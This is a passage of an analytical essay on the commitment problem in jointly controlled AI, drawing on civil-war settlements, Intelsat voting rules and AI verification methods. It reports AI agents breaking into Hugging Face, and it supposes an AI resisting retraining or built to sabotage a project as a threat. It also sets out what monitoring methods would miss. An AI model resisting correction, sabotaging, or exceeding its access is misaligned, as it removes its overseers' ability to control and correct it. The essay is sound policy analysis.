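Even disarmed rebels, with their one in ten chance, can therefore keep 0.2 of the prize if they already hold it. Together with 0.9 in the first period, that gives them the 1.1 they need to settle. Holding the money helps because each side would rather accept a slightly unfair division than fight a war to change it.

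The protection can fail after a discovery like the one at Bentiu. Suppose the region collects 0.15 and the government 0.85. Attacking would give the government only 0.8, so it leaves the region alone. Then somebody finds oil worth another 0.25 in the region. If the region keeps it all, the government still has 0.85, but attacking would now give it about 1.03. To avoid an attack, the region would have to give the government at least 70 percent of the new oil money.

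An independent body could pay the region instead, but only if the government can't cut off the money before it reaches that body. Chad had a similar arrangement for an oil pipeline that the World Bank helped finance. Oil income went into an account in London, and a Chadian law reserved most of it for needs such as health and education. Chad loosened the law soon after the money began to arrive. The Bank suspended its loans and had the account frozen, Chad threatened to stop production, and the two sides compromised. The arrangement ended in 2008, when Chad repaid the Bank early. Although the scheme was meant to reduce poverty rather than settle a war, a region relying on such an account would face the same risk that the government would change the rules or end the arrangement.

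### Sudan's oil after 2005

The war that began in southern Sudan in 1983 ended with another agreement in January 2005. At least 2 percent of the revenue from southern wells would go to the state where the oil was produced, and the national government in Khartoum and a new southern government would split the rest equally. Khartoum controlled the sales and paid the South its share, which made up nearly all of the southern government's income.

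From the argument above, we would expect Khartoum to have cheated as soon as it could. It did pay, though southern officials had no good way to check whether it paid in full. The campaign group Global Witness reported in 2009 that the government's production figures for several fields were 9 to 26 percent lower than those of the Chinese company operating there. The gap shows how much money could go missing without the South being able to tell, though it doesn't prove that Khartoum cheated. In October 2007 southern ministers walked out of the national government for about two months, with oil and the disputed border among their complaints.

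The South's army is the most obvious reason the payments continued. By the reasoning in the example, if the SPLA had an even chance of winning a new war, Khartoum would pay up to 0.4 of the prize even while holding all the money. Under the earlier autonomy, the South had soldiers inside Khartoum's army but no separate force. Khartoum also expected outside powers to reward it for completing the agreement, so the South's army may not fully explain the payments.

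The payments were also temporary by design, because the agreement let the South vote on independence after six years. Almost 99 percent of voters chose it in January 2011. Sudan thus experienced both outcomes that Lake and Rothchild describe, since the central government reabsorbed the South in 1983 and the South seceded in 2011.

Independence gave South Sudan the oil wells, but the only export pipeline ran through Sudan. The two governments could not agree on a transit fee, Sudan seized some of the oil in place of payment, and in January 2012 South Sudan shut down production. It went without nearly all its revenue for more than a year. Control over a source of income protects a group much less when its former enemy controls the route to the buyers.

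### Sankoh and the diamonds

Sierra Leone's 1999 Lomé Accord offered Foday Sankoh, leader of the Revolutionary United Front (RUF), something close to control of a source of revenue. He was to chair a commission that would license all gold and diamond exports, and the proceeds would go into a public account for purposes such as schools, health care and compensation for war victims.

However, the RUF already held the richest diamond fields, in the Kono district, and smuggled the stones out through Liberia. UN investigators estimated in 2000 that this trade earned between $25 million and $125 million a year. The commission could work only if the RUF handed over the fields. Sankoh would then have given up an income that his own men guarded in return for an office that the government could take away.

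Sankoh kept the fields, and the commission barely functioned. Fear of losing his only protection would explain this, but so would greed, and his record makes greed easy to believe. He lost the office as soon as he was jailed. The post was his personally, so it did nothing to protect the RUF's ordinary fighters. They disarmed without it over the next two years, after British troops had intervened and Guinea's army had inflicted heavy losses on them along the border.

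## How far the commitment problem carries over to a jointly controlled AI

A company or state that closed its own AI program in return for a vote over a shared one would be making the kind of trade that Foday Sankoh avoided when he kept his diamond fields. Extended from civil wars to AI, the commitment problem becomes an argument with four premises:

1. By joining, a party gives up its fallback, the means of securing its interests on its own.
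2. Control of the shared AI then shifts towards some of the principals.
3. Those principals can change the AI's objectives.
4. Nobody outside the group can stop them.

If all four premises are true, a party that loses control will get only what the others choose to leave it. A party can foresee this, so it may stay out and build its own AI, even if every party would prefer joint control to a race. If any premise is false, the conclusion doesn't follow. No rival states yet control an advanced AI together, so the evidence comes from proposals, formal models and looser partnerships.

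### Does joining mean giving up a fallback?

One detailed proposal for joint control is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would found a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members would need the project's approval to train any model using more than $10^{27}$ computing operations. They could keep their smaller models, armies and chip industries.

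How much a member gives up by joining depends on what it had before. The closest precedent is Intelsat, the organization through which the United States and its allies jointly owned a satellite network from 1964. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realized that they lacked the technology. They therefore gave up very little by joining. Today, a country with no prospect of building a leading AI model would also give up very little. Joining would not weaken it further, so it can accept any terms that are better than being left out. The commitment problem mainly affects parties that could each build a competitive AI.

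A party can also regain a fallback. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019 and relied on its models, but their contract had a clause that could have cut Microsoft off once OpenAI created AGI. In April 2026, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to host OpenAI's models and got rid of the clause (The Irish Times, *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*, 2026). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive license through 2032, but OpenAI will stop sharing frontier research beyond what Microsoft needs to sell products. Sweezy's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (2026) reported in June that Microsoft was developing its own frontier models.

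Microsoft had a license but no say over what OpenAI's models were for, so this was not joint control. It also had the money and data centers to start again. A member of a joint project might find starting again much harder if it had let its researchers leave and its chips go out of date.

### Does control shift, and towards whom?

Under Forethought's plan, half the project's computing capacity would be in the United States, and a contractor, perhaps an American company, would develop the AI. Whatever the voting rules, the country that hosts the machines and the engineers would probably learn more about the system than the other countries would.

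In Intelsat, by contrast, the strongest member, the United States, lost control and did not break the agreement. It began with 60.1 percent of the votes, but the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped its share at 40 percent. They also took management away from COMSAT, the company Washington had set up for the purpose, and let members build separate systems under an agreed procedure. The United States had accepted in 1964 that it would have to renegotiate, in exchange for getting favorable terms quickly.

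But the United States risked little by being generous, because armed forces had their own satellites and a smaller share of a telephone network did not endanger anyone's survival. Forethought acknowledges that the stakes would be higher with AGI.

### A policy that shifts control by design

Control can also shift without anybody acquiring more votes or chips, because the AI follows the policy that its principals chose. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, study an AI that acts for two principals with different goals and beliefs. A policy specifies what the AI does after any series of observations. It is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for the other, when each judges by its own beliefs.

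If the principals have the same beliefs, an older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that the AI should maximize a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights. Critch and Russell show that fixed weights are inadequate when beliefs differ.

In their example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the color, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the bet, and no policy with fixed weights can give them both 27.

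In the general result, principals A and B start with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$. Let $P_A$ be the probability that A's original beliefs gave to everything the AI has since observed, taking the AI's own actions as given, and let $E_A(a)$ be the utility that A would now expect from action $a$. Define $P_B$ and $E_B(a)$ in the same way. A policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some starting weights, the AI always chooses the action that maximizes

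$$w_A P_A E_A(a) + w_B P_B E_B(a)$$

The AI judges each principal's interests by that principal's own beliefs and gives more weight over time to the principal whose beliefs have predicted events better.

In the proof, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum of the utilities the two principals expect at the start, because the AI can randomize between policies. That sum is also the expected payoff in an imaginary problem where a coin flip, biased according to the weights, determines whether A's beliefs are true and A's utility counts, or B's beliefs are true and B's utility counts. The AI never sees the coin, but each observation is evidence about how it landed. The best policy updates on that evidence by Bayes' rule, which raises the weight of the principal whose beliefs better predicted the observations.

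Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A gives some event a probability of 0.8 while B gives it 0.2. If the event occurs, the AI multiplies A's weight by 0.8 and B's by 0.2. The table shows the weights rescaled to add up to 1, assuming that A and B disagree in the same way about each later event.

| What the AI has observed | A's weight | B's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
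| One event that A expected | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Two such events | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Three such events | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| One that A expected and one that B expected | 0.50 | 0.50 |

B signed because it expected to win. B saw an 80 percent chance that its weight would rise to 0.8 after the first event and a 20 percent chance that it would fall to 0.2, which gave an expected weight of 0.68. A expected 0.68 for itself for the same reason.

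How much B loses from a low weight depends on the goods being divided. With the cake utilities, the robot gives A everything once A's weight exceeds two-thirds, so one wrong prediction is enough to leave B with nothing. If each side's utility were instead the logarithm of its share, the robot would divide the goods in proportion to the weights, and B would still get 6 percent after two events.

The terms B accepted can thus marginalize it even if everyone carries them out, whereas disarmed rebels suffer because the government breaks its promise. An outsider who strictly enforced the agreement would therefore contribute to B's decline.

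### When the principals can still intervene

Critch and Russell assume that each principal knows the other's beliefs and still disagrees. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, explains why this may be unrealistic. If Alice knows that Bob has seen things she hasn't, she should learn from his beliefs rather than bet against them. Principals may also misreport their beliefs or exaggerate their alternatives to a deal to get better terms. A company that trains the shared AI will probably be better than its partners at predicting what the AI will observe, so a partner that accepts shifting weights may be betting against someone who knows more. Fixed weights would avoid this danger, but both sides would lose some of the gains they expect from shifting weights.

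The theorem also doesn't determine which starting weights the principals should choose. Even a policy that ignores B completely is Pareto-optimal. Critch notes that the parties will fall back on separate AIs if sharing isn't attractive enough, and says his model leaves out these alternatives.

Critch and Russell leave to future work the case where the principals continue to control the AI. They note that such a contract works only if the parties are still willing to uphold it after its bets are settled. Once the parties can intervene, they can also renegotiate, and the result depends on who has the power to do so.

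Suppose the AI divides a prize in proportion to the weights, and B could secure 10 percent of it by leaving. B would stay after the first event, when it gets 20 percent, but leave after the second, when it gets 6 percent. A can foresee this, so the two can only make bets that leave B with at least 10 percent. This limits how far B can be marginalized, but also the gains from betting.

If A alone can retrain the AI, the bet is one-sided, because A gains weight when it predicts correctly and can undo B's gain when B does. A might also cause the event it bet on. Critch and Russell don't prove any of this, but it suggests that shifting weights are acceptable to B only if A can't change them alone.

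### Can the stronger principals change the objectives?

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Partners in a shared AI would face several of the same problems. Developers can train an AI to refuse certain requests, but anyone with access to its parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, can undo this training at little expense. With current methods, a partner with a full copy and enough computing power can change the AI's objectives.

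Forethought's plan tries to prevent any one member from taking control of the AI alone. It would encrypt the AI's parameters and divide them among the founding members. At least two-thirds of those members would have to agree before anyone could unlock the parameters, and changes to the AI's basic objectives would need a supermajority. Forethought adds the condition "if technically feasible", and if the encryption failed, one member could still take control.

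Even a working lock on the shared AI's objectives would protect only the current system. Patell and Guest point out that AI systems help to develop their successors, so a guarantee has to survive each new generation. They also doubt that outsiders could easily rule out a secret system, since doing so might require tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country. A principal could therefore leave the shared AI's objectives alone and make it irrelevant by building a better AI.

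They also describe a "type shift" problem. Models of costly signals usually assume that a state's intentions stay the same, but governments change, and leaders may become more ambitious once they have overwhelming power. Even if a partner is sincere today, someone else may control the AI in five years.

### Can anybody outside stop them?

The state may be able to enforce agreements between companies. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a company that wants to cooperate cannot credibly promise to maintain its safety standards without external enforcement. A contract that a court will uphold can provide some of that enforcement. Before the 2026 renegotiation, Microsoft was reportedly considering legal action over OpenAI's plans to sell through Amazon (The Irish Times). The commitment problem assumes that nobody can stop a violator, which is false for partners in one country as long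 as the violator still has to obey the courts.

States have no court above them with comparable power. Their partners can cut off trade or withhold chips, but Patell and Guest warn that a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that has grown much richer and stronger through AI. In the civil-war example, the government owed the rebels 0.2 of a second-period prize worth 1, so a penalty slightly above 0.2 would have made it hand over that share. If AI made the prize ten times as large, the same share would be worth 2, and the penalty would have to be more than 2.

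Some AI partnerships between states may still work. Patell and Guest think it isn't clear that AI can give a country a decisive advantage over all its rivals. A country that merely gets ahead will still need suppliers and allies and be vulnerable to retaliation.

### Humans bargaining with an AI

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a different relationship, in which humanity bargains with AI itself over a fixed amount of resources. The AI's independence, $\theta$, runs from 0, when it can produce nothing without human help, to 1, when it doesn't need people at all. Humans need some share $x_h$ to be as well off as they were before AI. An AI that doesn't care about them, and that they can't harm, will give up at most $1-\theta$, the part of its output that depends on them. Once $\theta$ rises above $1-x_h$, no agreement can leave both sides better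 off than they would be without each other.

In one of Mohseni's examples $x_h$ is one-third, so such agreements are possible until the AI is two-thirds independent. But the AI's bargaining power grows as it becomes more independent, and the stronger side may not offer such an agreement even when one is possible. Humans fall below their old standard of living when $\theta$ is only about 0.34.

The commitment result comes from a two-period model. After the first period, humans can either halt the transition to a more capable AI and keep their existing agreement, or let it continue and bargain again from a weaker position. They will halt it if they expect to get less from the new bargain, even when some division of the later gains would leave both sides better off. If the AI could commit in the first period to giving humans a share later, those gains need not be lost. Rebels face the same commitment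 problem before disarming.

An AI that cares moderately about humans does not necessarily solve the commitment problem. Mohseni computed one example over a grid of possible second periods. Wasteful halts occurred in 65 percent of them when the AI gave human welfare no weight, and in 86 percent when it gave it a weight of 0.8 out of 1. The more caring AI offered a better first agreement, so humans had more to lose by continuing. The halts disappeared at weights of 0.998 and above. These percentages depend on the example's numbers and are not forecasts.

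None of this models principals bargaining with one another. But Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the second party is the people who control it, and what matters is how much they care about everyone else. On that reading, the commitment result would apply to a member that could still shut the project down but expected to lose control later.

Another result helps identify which members would keep their leverage. If the AI's owners can buy an input from several identical suppliers, each supplier gets only what it would have had without a deal. A country that makes irreplaceable chipmaking equipment could therefore hold out for better terms, while one that contributes money or electricity probably could not.

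### How an AI differs from an army

Members of a joint AI project don't have to demobilize. Disarming weakens rebels abruptly, but a state that stops training its own AI keeps its army and its old models, and its position weakens gradually as those models fall behind. If AI progress is slow, a member might be marginalized without ever being provoked to leave, as in Fearon's model of small concessions. A sudden jump in the shared AI's abilities would be more like disarmament, because the member would have to decide beforehand whether to stay and take the risk.

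Software can also be copied, so a member can hand over an AI model and still have it, unlike a rebel who hands over a rifle. This makes a promise to give up one's own AI hard to verify. It also means that every member could keep a copy of the shared AI as a fallback, which no army merger can offer. The copy would be less useful to a member with few chips. A member with 5 percent of the group's computing power could run the same model, but do only about a twentieth as much work with it.

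Joint control of an AI may also create new wealth, whereas most peace settlements divide what already exists. In the two-period example, the rebels needed 1.1, but the whole first-period prize was worth only 1. Suppose an AI company would also get 1.1 by staying independent, and could enforce nothing in the second period if it joined. If pooling raised the first-period prize to 1.2, its partners could pay it 1.1 immediately, and the commitment problem would disappear. But if the gains came only in the second period, the company would still refuse, however large they were, because it couldn't count on receiving any of that period's prize.

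After a civil war, the period of danger usually ends once a new government and army are in place. With a jointly controlled AI, it may have no clear end, because each new generation of AI could shift power again. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about rivals who expect to catch up, since reassurance then has to last only until they do. But if a small lead helps its holder build a bigger one, the weaker members will need protection indefinitely.

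The timing of any renegotiation therefore matters. Forethought's draft treaty is an interim arrangement, like the first Intelsat agreement, and calls for permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's weaker members gained from waiting because the permanent terms gave them more influence. But if AGI strengthens the country that hosts it, the other members would negotiate their permanent rights just after losing much of their bargaining power.

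## Who could guarantee the terms of a jointly controlled AI

Members of a joint AI project who expect to lose bargaining power could ask an outsider to hold the stronger members to the terms. Those terms might forbid anyone to change the AI's objectives without the others' consent, give each member a share of the computing time, and ban secret rival systems. Walter's conditions for a believable guarantor still apply. The outsider must have an interest in keeping its word, be able to punish whoever breaks the terms, and show beforehand that it will act.

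| Candidate | What it could do | Condition it mainly lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger state | Fine, seize or use force | Interest, if it would rather take the AI for itself |
| A court | Order a party to comply or pay damages | Power over states |
| An international agency | Inspect and publish its findings | Power to punish |
| A supplier of chips or computing | Cut off a violator | Interest in punishing its best customers |
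| The AI itself | Carry out agreed terms automatically | Resolve that survives retraining |

### States, courts, agencies and suppliers

If the principals are companies in one country, their government is strong enough to punish any of them, but it may also want the AI. Syria guaranteed Lebanon's 1976 settlement and kept troops there until 2005, and a government that stepped in to protect a junior partner might likewise end up controlling the AI. If the principals are the most powerful states, no stronger outsider exists, so any protection has to come from the states themselves, through their votes and whatever capacity they keep.

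A court can bind companies but not great powers, and it tends to act late even against companies. OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026, and California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Damages awarded years later can compensate a partner for lost revenue, but they are less useful to a partner that has lost its say over the AI's objectives, because by then the altered AI may have helped build its successor.

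A court also needs somebody with the right and the will to sue. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign coalition, reports that attorneys general secured commitments from OpenAI about safety decisions, including how quickly to resume training after an incident. OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of these decisions, but the coalition sees early signs that it is not providing the expected oversight. If the coalition is right, a promise that public officials can enforce still depends on whether they choose to enforce it.

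An international agency would probably resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites but cannot punish violators. The IAEA can refer a case to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto action. A similar AI agency could not get the Council to act against the United States or China, the two states most likely to lead in AI. It would also depend on its members for money, as UN peacekeeping does.

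Suppliers of computing would not need an army to punish a violator. A cloud company can switch off a customer's access immediately, but a chip maker that stops deliveries weakens a customer more slowly. Suppose each member's stock of chips doubles every year and the supplier stops deliveries to a violator. After a year the violator has half the computing it would otherwise have had, but it still has every chip it owned when it broke the terms. If it can get what it wants from the violation within a few months, the cutoff comes too late.

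A supplier also loses revenue by punishing a large customer, and its own government may forbid it to act or order it to stop supplying someone else. The threat to cut off supply is strongest if the violator has no other source, as Mohseni's result on irreplaceable inputs suggests. A supplier could show resolve by signing a contract to cut off any member that breaks the terms, but someone would then have to decide whether a breach had occurred.

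### What inspectors could prove, and to whom

Like cease-fire monitors, inspectors can verify whether a party has broken the terms but can't enforce them. Unreliable inspectors can also discourage an enforcer who would otherwise act. Suppose that in 1,000 inspections, 50 involve a member who is cheating. If the inspectors catch 90 percent of the cheating members and wrongly accuse 5 percent of the honest ones, they make 45 correct accusations and about 48 false ones. Because just over half of the accusations are false, a supplier who would lose its largest customer by enforcing the terms has a good excuse to wait. If a second, independent test with the same error rates has to confirm each accusation, about 94 percent of the confirmed ones are correct.

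Most proposals for verifying AI agreements start with chips, because training an advanced AI takes a very large number of them. Inspectors could compare sales records with the chips they find in data centers, and use electricity consumption to look for undeclared sites. These checks could show the other members roughly how much computing power a country has, but not what the country uses it for.

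To let others check a training run, a developer could save copies of the AI at regular intervals, along with the data used in between. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random, repeat the training and check that the results matched. If the developer had falsified 5 percent of the intervals, a check of 60 intervals would detect it about 95 percent of the time. If it had falsified 0.1 percent, the same check would detect it only about 6 percent of the time. Patell and Guest noted that undoing an AI's trained refusals takes little computing, so the smaller falsification is more worrying for a member who fears a secret change of objectives.

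A fingerprint, a short number computed from all of the AI's parameters, is better for detecting small changes because changing even one parameter produces a different number. Members could record the fingerprint of the version they agreed on and check later fingerprints against it without seeing the parameters. However, somebody has to show that a later fingerprint comes from the AI that is running, and not from an untouched copy on another machine.

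Special chips could help guarantee the terms, because a chip can use a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement about which program it is running. Someone in another country can check the signature, but relying on it means trusting whoever designed and made the chip, and trusting that nobody has extracted the key. Chinese and American members might each suspect the other country's chips of containing a back door.

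| Method | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and watching power use | Roughly how much computing a member has | What the chips are doing |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether the developer's record of the run is honest | Small changes, and runs with no record |
| A fingerprint of the parameters | Whether the agreed version has changed | New instructions to an unchanged AI |
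| Signed statements from chips | What those chips are running | Chips without the mechanism |

Even perfect results from the last three methods would not rule out a secret AI on undeclared chips. They would also be weak evidence of how an AI will behave. The host could give the AI new instructions that favored the host, and the fingerprint could still match.

Inspection can also expose secrets. Anyone who repeats part of a training run normally has to see the parameters and the data, which a company or an army may refuse to show a rival. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes cryptographic methods that let parties train a model together without either seeing the other's unencrypted data or model. An AI inspector might be another solution. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI could commit to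 erasing private information, whereas people cannot forget at will. Such an inspector could examine a member's records, report only whether the member complied, and then delete what it learned. Both sides would first have to agree that the inspector was honest.

Hardware-enabled guarantees go further, because the chip enforces a rule as well as reporting on it. For example, a chip could be designed not to run the shared AI unless two-thirds of the members had signed a new permission that month. Dafoe and colleagues mention trusted hardware among the technologies that could support contractual commitments without a central authority. Such hardware would be most useful to states.

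But the member hosting the chips in its data center could spend years trying to defeat the lock, and the other members would depend on seals, alarms and visits to notice. Older chips would not have the lock at all. The lock can also only prevent actions, so it can't make the host pay out revenue unless the other members threaten to withhold permission.

### The evaluators and the accord of 2026

No group of rival principals has tried these arrangements on a shared AI. The closest evidence comes from promises AI companies made about their own systems. These promises show how much access inspectors get when the company they inspect helps write the rules, though they are not pacts among the principals of one AI.

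In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised his company would do the same. On October 15, Anthropic said it had begun with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They did not get access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

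Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public. SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical risks for Anthropic, is in a lower tier of evaluators that need approval to publish.

OpenAI offered less. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, lists four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, according to a safety researcher quoted in Boise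 State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose good assessors but has not kept Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called the promise an overstatement that the company wanted to "quietly walk back". OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. The promise was vague enough that both sides can claim to be right. Before any member of a pact over a shared AI gave something up in return for inspection, the pact would have to specify which records, people and machines inspectors can reach.

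Apollo's terms bar it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This protection would be useful in a joint project because other members could treat a refusal as a warning, even if they never learned the secret behind it.

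These evaluators can all verify but not enforce. Their only sanction is publicity, which works if a regulator, customer or court responds to it. The companies also choose their evaluators. In a joint project, all the members could choose and pay the inspectors together, so a host that disliked a finding could not replace them on its own.

The White House accord of September 29 has a similar weakness. President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the signed text as saying it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". The accord creates no common auditor appointed by the government and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

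The companies met officials on December 3 and agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They would only "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. The American government has the power to punish these companies and an obvious interest in their safety. But Walter's theory also requires visible resolve, and a voluntary accord gives little sign that the government would punish a company for breaking the terms.

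A company can also change its own promises. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety precautions by the time its models reached the third. It released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025 without the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised for the fourth. A spokesperson told Obsolete, for its article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, that the 2023 policy was outdated. The company also pointed out that its newer policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level.

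In February 2026, Anthropic also revised its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, so that the pledge no longer applies when Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor. The exception covers a close race, when a pause would set Anthropic back most and a rival deciding whether to pause too would most need to rely on the pledge. Anthropic may have had good reasons for both changes, but it needed nobody else's consent to make them, whereas a treaty could require every member to agree to an amendment.

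### The AI as its own guarantor

The principals could instead ask the AI to carry out the terms. Suppose two principals each decide whether to keep an agreement or secretly build a rival system. If both keep it, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both cheat, each gets 2. A principal who cheats alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. Whatever the other does, each does better by cheating, so both cheat and end up with 2.

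Suppose the first member hands its decision to a program that keeps the agreement only if the second member does. The second member can no longer get 4 by being the only one to cheat. It gets 3 if it keeps the agreement and 2 if it cheats, so it keeps the agreement. Dafoe and colleagues use this kind of game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, to show why a conditional commitment can succeed where better communication would not. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI agents could make such commitments with conditions too complex for an ordinary contract.

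The commitment lasts only as long as nobody can replace the program. In the two-period civil-war example, the government owed the disarmed rebels 0.2 of the prize. If an AI held that share for them and the government could retrain the AI at a cost of 0.05, the government would do so and gain 0.15. Retraining or replacing the AI therefore has to cost the government more than 0.2, but it doesn't have to be impossible.

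An AI could make retraining harder by resisting it, but developers are trying to prevent this. In its OpenAI pilot, Apollo is investigating whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that control them or their successors. An AI that blocked its own retraining to protect a weak member from a strong one would fail that test. If the AI had misunderstood the agreement or learned the wrong goals, its resistance would also make it hard for the members to correct it.

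People have faced this trade-off with simpler machines. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to guarantee nuclear retaliation if its leaders were incapacitated. The threat was more believable because it didn't depend on a surviving leader's decision, but this left little chance to stop a mistaken launch. Keeping people in charge doesn't always prevent errors. In 2003, an automated American missile defense system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it.

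The same ability to commit also makes threats believable. Suppose a joint AI produces a prize worth 1, which two members divide equally. One of them builds an AI that will irreversibly sabotage the project unless its owner gets 0.8. The other would get nothing from a sabotaged project, so it is better off accepting 0.2. If both members build such an AI, they can't satisfy both demands and the project is lost. Hammond and colleagues warn of commitment races in which several parties bind themselves to incompatible demands.

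Requiring every affected member's consent before a commitment takes effect would rule out most threats inside the group, because nobody would agree to be the target. It would not protect outsiders from threats the members made together, or stop a member from building a separate AI to make its own threats.

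## Votes, retained capacity, reserved domains and revenue in a jointly controlled AI

If no outsider can reliably punish the strongest states, members of a joint AI project have to rely on what they control under its rules. As rough equivalents of the four kinds of power sharing, members could vote on the AI's objectives, retain their own computing power, keep some of their affairs outside the AI's authority, and own a share of its earnings. As with civil-war pacts, much depends on how easily the stronger members could take each of these back.

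### Votes over objectives, retraining and deployment

Like a cabinet seat, a vote should let a member learn what the others are planning and perhaps block it. In an AI project, a member would most want to block changes to the AI's objectives, the retraining that puts those changes into effect, and the deployment of new versions. Its power to block them depends on how the project sets voting shares and how those shares change over time.

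Intelsat, the jointly owned satellite network, tried two systems. The first, which began in 1964, set quotas based on estimates of telephone traffic. *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965) lists 61 percent for the United States, 8.4 for Britain and 6.1 each for France and West Germany. (The 60.1 percent in Forethought's history of Intelsat appears to be an error, because the 19 founders' quotas add up to 100 only if the American quota is 61.) New members' quotas reduced everyone else's in proportion but could not exceed 17 percent in total, so the United States would keep at least 83 percent of its 61 percent, or 50.6 percent.

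The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) gave the United States' partners some power to block its proposals. On 14 matters, including budgets and the type of satellite, the United States needed another 12.5 votes from its partners. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so at least 4 had to come from Europe. If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the requirement on some of these matters fell to 8.5, and the Europeans could no longer block a decision that the United States and the other three supported.

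The Europeans could also lose their veto without anyone breaking a rule. Once new members from outside Europe held about 4.4 percent, the United States could get the 12.5 points it needed without any European votes. Intelsat made most decisions unanimously, so the thresholds may have mattered mainly as a threat. But a small member of an AI project should still worry about losing its blocking minority when the project admits its rival's allies.

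From 1973, Intelsat's operating agreement reset each member's investment share every March to match its share of all charges for satellite use over the previous six months, with a minimum of 0.05 percent. Votes broadly followed these shares. According to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), no governor on the board could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, and any excess was split equally among the others. Important decisions needed either two-thirds of the votes from at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, however many votes they held. On a board of 20, a United States with 40 percent could block a proposal under the two-thirds rule, but 17 other governors could still pass it.

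| Period | American share | What determined it |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 61% of votes | Estimated telephone traffic |
| 1964 to 1973, at the lowest | 50.6% of votes | The 17% limit on new members |
| From 1973 | No more than 40% of votes | The cap |
| Mid-1990s | 19% of investment | Actual use |

The last figure comes from GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress. The formula could also raise a share. Aviation Week's *Comsat boosts its share of Intelsat to 20%* reports that the share held by COMSAT, the company that represented the United States, rose about 2 percent in a single year.

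Intelsat could measure each member's use from its own bills, so it didn't need the kind of census that Lebanon's factions could not agree to hold. Members whose shares grew had to pay those whose shares shrank. The payment was based on what the satellites had cost, less depreciation and debts, and ignored future profits. Suppose an AI project owns data centers worth $100 billion on its books, but investors value the whole project at $1 trillion. Under Intelsat's rule, a member whose share fell from 20 to 5 percent would receive $15 billion for a stake that investors value at $150 billion.

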